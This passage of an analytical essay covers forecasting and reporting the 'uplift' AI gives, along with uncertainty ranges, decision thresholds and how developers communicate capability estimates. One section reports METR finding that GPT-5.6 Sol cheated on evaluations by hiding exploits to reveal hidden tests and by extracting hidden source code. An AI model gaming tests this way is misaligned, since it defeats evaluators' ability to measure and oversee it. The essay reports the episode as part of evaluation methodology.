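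A perfectly calibrated forecaster would give a higher risk if the law passes than if it doesn't, because its passing is a sign that the threat is high. Anyone who took the difference between the two forecasts to be the law's effect would wrongly conclude that the law, which halves the risk, increases it by almost half.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about mask mandates and COVID-19 deaths. It proposes asking what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately and everything else initially stayed the same. That is the right question, but asking it doesn't make the answer checkable.

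Conditions about AI capability, such as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study of epidemic risk, have a similar weakness because experts may take them as a sign of wider progress. Epidemics are also too rare for later events to test such forecasts.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Karger and colleagues also propose a way to hold people accountable for forecasts that will never resolve. They divide forecasters with good records into two groups, and each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer. If forecasters can't coordinate and expect the others to work hard on the question, they should do best by working out the true answer themselves.

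In a randomised experiment on questions with known answers, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no accuracy score. Karger and colleagues then had superforecasters estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The forecasters converged on a ranking that the researchers consider sound in hindsight, but checking it would require other people to estimate the policies' real effects.

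This method can fail for uplift because forecasters can all be wrong in the same direction. In the medians Parry and colleagues reported, every group of forecasters overestimated how well novices would do with AI. Without the trial, a forecaster who expected 5% would have scored badly against a panel that expected 27%.

Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information that only they have, since the other group won't use it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But this doesn't work for a developer's confidential test results, which outsiders can't find.

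### Worlds that researchers can run again

In a computer simulation, researchers can save the state of the simulated world and run it both with and without a single change, which lets them check a counterfactual forecast against what happens.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, used this approach in a programme called FOCUS. In *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, IARPA explained that organisations regularly draw lessons from claims about what would have worked, but that very little research had measured whether these counterfactual forecasts were accurate. Hundreds of people then predicted outcomes in complex simulations, according to IARPA's *Intelligence Value*.

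*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes an IARPA-funded competition in which teams of three spent 12 hours analysing "what if" versions of simulated games. The paper compares ways of combining the members' forecasts, a rare test of performance weighting on counterfactual questions. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about what actually happened in the games made the combined forecasts slightly worse than equal weighting did, by 0.0019 on the competition's error score. Averaging in each person's earlier forecasts improved them by 0.0066. These differences are tiny and the paper gives no significance tests, so the result is only weak evidence against Cooke's method. It is still a reason not to assume that people who forecast ordinary events well will be equally good at counterfactuals.

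Simulations can also test AI forecasters, which matters if analysts use AI models in place of human experts. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave AI models a report on a game of Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilisations, and asked about later turns. Their answers included a value that the outcome should fall below only 10% of the time. For a civilisation's treasury 180 to 210 turns ahead, the outcome fell below that value about half the time, because the models had badly underestimated how often things go wrong over long periods.

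In pilot studies, Lee and colleagues changed a civilisation's government or gave it 500 gold. On average, all nine models gave more accurate forecasts of the altered game when told about the change. But in a separate check, a real change of government raised Claude Opus 4.5's error from 0.169 to 0.360, while a meaningless condition barely changed it (0.165). Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if", though it doesn't show that the model responded correctly.

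People may find such worlds hard to forecast too. Ten volunteers answered 24 questions about two of the games, and their combined forecasts did about as well as giving every possible answer equal probability. The pilot was small, but if people do no better than that on a test, it can't be used to tell who is good at counterfactual reasoning.

Lee and colleagues also suggest running a simulation many times from the same starting point, so that one can compare a forecast with how often an event happens instead of with a single outcome. For uplift, one could simulate an attack 1,000 times with AI help and 1,000 times without it, then check whether an analyst's range contained the difference in results. This would test the analyst's reasoning and the width of the range, but only in a simulated world whose rules somebody wrote. The Ground Truth programme, which Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues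 (2023) describe in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?*, also used simulations to test social scientists' methods because the researchers knew the true answers.

Some organisations can separately check whether the simulation resembles reality. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, used simulations at Amazon to train a forecasting model for a new stock-control policy, then compared its forecasts with what happened in two real deployments. They concluded that simulated data can support forecasts before any real data exist. Amazon could make that comparison because it went on to use the policy, but nobody can check a simulated biological attack this way.

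Analysts could use old records to partly check their ranges. *Predicting the Past* (2026) proposes that historians predict what is in missing or classified documents, then compare their predictions with whatever later turns up. Analysts could do this for past weapons programmes, for example by giving a range for how long a group spent on a step, then checking the files. The files would show how attackers fared without AI, so this would test ranges for the baseline but not for the uplift.

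## Reporting a range and making a decision with it

Most people who use an uplift estimate will read only a sentence or two about it. If those sentences leave out the baseline or the analyst's confidence in the range, readers can't use the estimate properly, however careful the analysis was.

### A template for the statement

An uplift statement can follow this form:

> For [people] attempting [task] within [time], we estimate that [AI system] changes [outcome] by [central value, stated as a median or mean], compared with [baseline]. We are [number]% certain that the true value is between [low] and [high]. We based the estimate on [kind of evidence] and assumed [main assumption]. We would change it if [finding].

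Here is a poor statement that someone might write after reading about the laboratory trial of 153 novices:

> Testing suggests that the model could give novices up to 2.6 times uplift, although there is some uncertainty around this figure.

The 2.6 is the top of the trial's interval for a typical further task, which runs from 0.74 to 2.62. A reader can't tell what the model multiplies by 2.6, what the comparison is, or that the same data are compatible with no uplift at all. The writer has also ignored transfer uncertainty. Filling in the template with the trial's median and a transfer factor of 2 gives:

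> For people with little laboratory experience who have eight weeks to complete a typical task of the kind needed to make a virus, we estimate that a current AI model multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 (median), compared with the internet alone. We are 95% certain that the true value is between 0.5 and 3.6, and we see a 5% chance that it is above 3. The estimate comes from one randomised trial of mid-2025 models and assumes that differences in people, tasks and models change the result by at most a factor of 2 either way. It does not cover real attacks. We would raise the estimate if current models passed tests built from the points where the trial's models gave bad advice.

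This is much longer, but a shorter version would have to leave out something a reader could get wrong.

Much of the wording follows *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) wrote for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). They discourage "about" and "up to", because different readers interpret them differently, and "best estimate", because it could mean the most likely value, the median or the mean. They prefer "95% certain" to "95% probability", because readers may mistake a probability for the share of people affected. They also recommend one or two significant figures in most cases. An analyst who gives the chance of exceeding one limit should consider giving it for a second value too, because readers tend to fix on a single number. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that some of this advice is their own judgement, because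 the research is limited.

They would probably object to the ratio in the rewritten statement if the statement were for the general public, because experiments suggest that relative figures sway people even when they also see the absolute change. For that audience, "6 novices in 100 would grow the virus instead of 2" is better than "threefold uplift".

### When several figures are better than one range

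Sometimes an estimate depends mostly on a choice about what to count that more data would not settle. The analyst should then report a separate figure for each choice.

METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

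| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The average of these figures is roughly 117 hours, which none of the scoring rules produces. A single range of 5 to 11,400 hours would run from less than a working day to more than five years of full-time work, and would not show how much of the gap comes from the scoring. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave one range of 75 to 350 minutes around an estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes.

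Which figure to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether Sol could do research unaided should give most weight to 11.3 hours, which counts cheating attempts as failures, because stealing an answer isn't doing research. That figure may still be too low, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting the cheating attempts as successes makes more sense for someone who cares only whether the model gets the answer, but METR does not think its tasks can reliably measure a horizon anywhere near 270 hours.

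Scoring all cheating attempts as failures, and then all as successes, is like setting worst-case bounds for missing results in a trial. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, even though exclusion looks more neutral.

The choice also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

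A reasonable test is whether the estimate under one assumption falls outside the range under another. Here, 71 hours is outside 5 to 40, and 11.3 is outside 13 to 11,400. If the analyst can say how likely each assumption is, the report can include a combined figure beside the separate ones. This applies to the law that requires a filter, which the developer might have kept anyway. Assigning probabilities wouldn't help with Sol, because the scoring rules partly measure different things.

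METR considers none of its three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR gave no probability that this conclusion was wrong. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, although METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review.

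### How readers respond to ranges

Developers may worry that a range will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on this. In its first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw a single figure, some saw the figure with a numerical range, and some saw it with a statement that it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the figure was 4.5 when it appeared alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the statement. The difference between 4.5 and 4.3 was small enough to be due to chance.

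Across four online experiments with 4,249 people, ranges reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and vague sentences reduced it by 0.55. Ranges hardly affected trust in the people who produced the number. In one experiment, a range significantly reduced trust in the number only when it lacked a central value, which is a good reason to print a central value with the range. In a test on a live BBC News article, some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% and others saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside it. Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but did not trust it significantly less.

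Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.26 for a vague statement that the number was uncertain. In a second study, adding a range to a forecast of the coming week's deaths had no significant effect on trust. Neither study found that ranges increase trust, so the reason to use them has to be that they are useful.

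These results count strongly against writing "there is some uncertainty around this figure", but they may be too reassuring about uplift estimates. The numbers tested were mostly official statistics, while an uplift estimate may come from a company that wants to sell the model. Earlier research on government risk estimates was more mixed. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Hart and colleagues found only four experiments on policymakers, their advisers or interest groups.

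Readers who trust a range may still not notice how wide it is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, the change made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. A writer who reports a range as wide as "0.5 to 3.6" should therefore add that it includes both no uplift and a tripling.

Readers' motivations and worldviews can also affect which values in an ambiguous range they think are likely, as Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found in two studies in *Seeing What You Want to See*. Differences in numerical skill did not explain the effect, but making the correct interpretation clear weakened it.

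*At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that people differ a great deal in how they read a range, even without a strong motive. Hart and colleagues report that between 8% and 12% of participants in that research thought values near the ends were the most likely. Giving a central estimate and a confidence level reduced both this mistake and the more common one of treating every value in the range as equally likely.

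If a report says only that AI has made research 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast, a company's supporters can quote 1.2 and its critics 2.4. Adding that the median is 1.7 and the chance of exceeding 2 is 22% makes such selective quoting harder.

### Deciding when the range includes the limit

Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards if AI at least doubles the pace of its research. Its analysts estimate that research is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 2.4. The central value is below the limit, so the company may think it doesn't have to do anything. But the range also implies a chance that the true speedup is above 2:

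1. **Take natural logarithms of the ends.** They are 0.18 and 0.88. The midpoint is 0.53, which converts back to 1.7.
2. **Find the standard deviation.** A 90% range on a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle. Half the width is 0.35, so one standard deviation is 0.21.
3. **Measure the distance to the limit.** The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which is 0.16 above the midpoint, or 0.78 standard deviations.
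4. **Look up the share of a bell curve beyond that point.** It is about 22%.

The answer depends on the shape of the distribution. A bell curve on an ordinary scale gives 29%, and spreading the 90% evenly across the range gives 35%.

Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if the speedup is above 2. At a 22% chance of that, the expected loss without them is $22 million. The safeguards are worth buying whenever the chance is above 10%, which it is under all three shapes, so the company doesn't need to decide which shape is right. If the safeguards cost $30 million, the break-even chance would be 30%, and the company would need to decide which shape is right before it could choose.

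The $100 million has to be the loss the safeguards would prevent. If they prevented only 40% of it, the break-even chance would be 25%, and a 22% chance would be too low to justify their cost.

The width of the range can also change the decision when the central value stays the same.

| 90% range | Central value | Chance of exceeding 2 | Does acting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1.9 | 1.7 | 1% | No |
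| 1.2 to 2.4 | 1.7 | 22% | Yes |
| 0.9 to 3.2 | 1.7 | 34% | Yes |

This gives a company whose estimate is below the limit a reason to collect better evidence, since a narrower range might save it the cost of the safeguards. But it also gives the company a reason to claim a narrower range than it should. In tests of overconfidence, some people's ranges were only 40% as wide as they should have been. If that is true of the range of 1.5 to 1.9, the real chance of exceeding 2 is about 17%, and the safeguards are worth their cost.

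The calculation assumes that the loss jumps at the limit, from no loss at 1.9 to the full loss at 2.1. If harm rises gradually with the speedup, the analyst should estimate the harm at each value and average it over the distribution. A fixed limit is cruder, but it is easier to commit to in advance and easier for outsiders to check.

### Precaution, or waiting for better evidence

Under a precautionary rule, the company would act unless it could show that the speedup was below the limit. One version is to act whenever the top of the 90% range is above 2, meaning the chance of exceeding the limit is more than 5%.

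| Rule | Acts when the chance is above | Makes sense if acting costs | Decision at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act if the central value is above the limit | 50% | Half of the loss it prevents | Do nothing |
| Compare the cost with the loss, as above | 10% | A tenth of the loss | Act |
| Act if the top of the 90% range is above the limit | 5% | A twentieth of the loss | Act |

Every rule for acting on a range therefore contains a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody has stated it. Using the central value, which looks neutral, is right only if unnecessary safeguards are as bad as a missed danger, and that is hard to defend when the danger is a catastrophe.

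Precaution is useful when people can't agree on the size of the loss, or when those making the estimate have a reason to skew it. But a wide enough range always triggers it. A range of 0.5 to 2.1 is centred on almost no speedup, yet the company would still have to act. If it followed this rule for every threat it knew little about, it could spend most of its money on the threats it had studied least.

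The company could also wait for better evidence, but waiting helps only if the evidence could change the decision. If the central value stayed at 1.7, a study would have to produce a range slightly narrower than 1.4 to 2.1 to bring the chance below 10%.

Suppose a study would settle the question completely in three months, and that both the loss and the cost of the safeguards build up evenly over a year. Leaving out the cost of the study, the company has these options:

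- **Use the safeguards all year, whatever the study finds:** $10 million.
- **Wait three months without safeguards, then add them only if the study shows they are needed:** an expected $7.2 million.
- **Add the safeguards now and remove them if the study shows they aren't needed:** an expected $4.2 million.

The study is worth having, but the company should keep safeguards in place while the study runs. Over those three months, safeguards cost $2.5 million, and going without them has an expected cost of $5.5 million. The company can act before the study finishes because it can lift a temporary restriction later. It can't recall a model once people have downloaded copies, so the safeguard before such a release is to wait for the study's results.

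### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress is the closest real case, because it includes a number. Kwa quotes the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic called the acceleration from AI "well short of" a sustained doubling. He adds that the company has not published its method. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast.

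Neither verdict, as reported, includes a central value or a range. The change in wording between April and August could mean that Anthropic's estimate rose from 1.3 to 1.8, or only that different people wrote the two documents. In experiments described by Hart and colleagues, most people who were told that a chance was "more than" or "less than" some figure assumed it was close to that figure. If the same applies here, many readers will take "not yet twice as fast" to mean 1.9, which may be too high.

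According to Kwa, the median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey was that AI had multiplied people's output by four. METR suspects that answers to Anthropic's surveys are too high because people consider the tasks they now do with AI, not their old ones. Under the formula Kwa uses to convert researcher speed into total progress, researchers must be about 3.5 times as productive for total progress to double. Taken at face value, the survey's fourfold gain would put total progress at 2.1 times its normal pace, above the threshold. Anthropic must therefore discount the survey heavily or rely on something else, and outsiders can't see which.

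Some outsiders have seen more evidence than the public has. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, lists unpublished results from the company's internal monitoring for acceleration among the evidence METR received.

Anthropic judges some newer models partly by comparison with older ones. According to *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic considered Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos, and so below every threshold that Mythos had not passed. He accepts the logic, but complains that the autonomy tests are saturated, meaning they are now too easy to distinguish between models, and that the company is "going on vibes". Any mistake about Mythos would carry over to Opus 5. Anthropic uses a similar comparison for chemical and biological weapons. It treats Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons but not novel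 ones. Because it judges the risk to be no greater than that of Mythos 5, it gives Opus 5 the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8.

OpenAI has been more cautious about cyber capability, treating a model as having reached a level when OpenAI "cannot rule out" that it has. This is sensible if the safeguards impose only a small burden compared with the harm from the attacks they might prevent. But the phrase could describe a 5% chance or a 45% chance, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI thinks the model has probably reached the level or is only being careful.

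In the example with a 22% chance, a company could honestly write either "we do not believe that AI has doubled the pace of our research" or "we cannot rule out that AI has doubled the pace of our research". Under many policies, the first sentence would lead to no action and the second to stronger safeguards. A policy should therefore state the probability at which the company has to act, so that the outcome doesn't depend on which sentence someone chooses to write.

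### Should developers publish the range?

The main argument for publishing the range is that other people may weigh the cost of safeguards differently. Suppose a company thinks that safeguards would cost a quarter of the loss they prevent. A government that also counts harm to the public might put the cost at only a tenth of the loss. If the chance of the loss is 22%, the company would do nothing, but the government would want it to act. If the company publishes only "below the threshold", the government won't find out that they disagree. Publishing ranges regularly would also show whether the estimate is moving towards the threshold, which would give regulators time to prepare.

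One objection is that a range based mostly on judgement will look like a measurement. Stating what kind of evidence the range is based on helps with this, and a company that has no idea can say so. When EFSA's assessors think a probability could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, they report that they cannot reach a conclusion. A company that reports this should not treat the threshold as unmet.

Critics will certainly also quote the top of the range without the rest. But they already make their own estimates from whatever the company publishes, and Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift is 2.5.

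The case for secrecy is stronger in some areas than in others. Test results that show which steps of a biological attack a model helps with could be useful to attackers, and figures on research speed could encourage rivals to go faster. But a range reveals much less than the evidence behind it. Anthropic has also already announced an eightfold rise in the code its staff merge. If the evidence must stay private, an outside reviewer could see it and publish their own range. METR cautions against treating its evaluation of Sol as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

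The range matters less when a model already has the strongest safeguards the company would use, since no plausible value would change the decision. It matters more again when the company wants to relax those safeguards.

For research speed, I think the case for publishing is clearly stronger, because the threshold is a number and the company must already have some view of how far below it the current pace is. When the law or a decision-maker requires a plain verdict, EFSA puts the verdict first and the uncertainty in the body of the report or an annex. Anthropic could do the same by keeping its one-sentence conclusion and adding, further down, a central value, a 90% range and the chance of exceeding 2.

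A threshold such as "significantly help" contains no number to compare the range with. Publishing the range would still be useful. If a company estimated the uplift at 5 to 15 percentage points and judged the threshold unmet, readers would learn that the company does not consider that much help significant.
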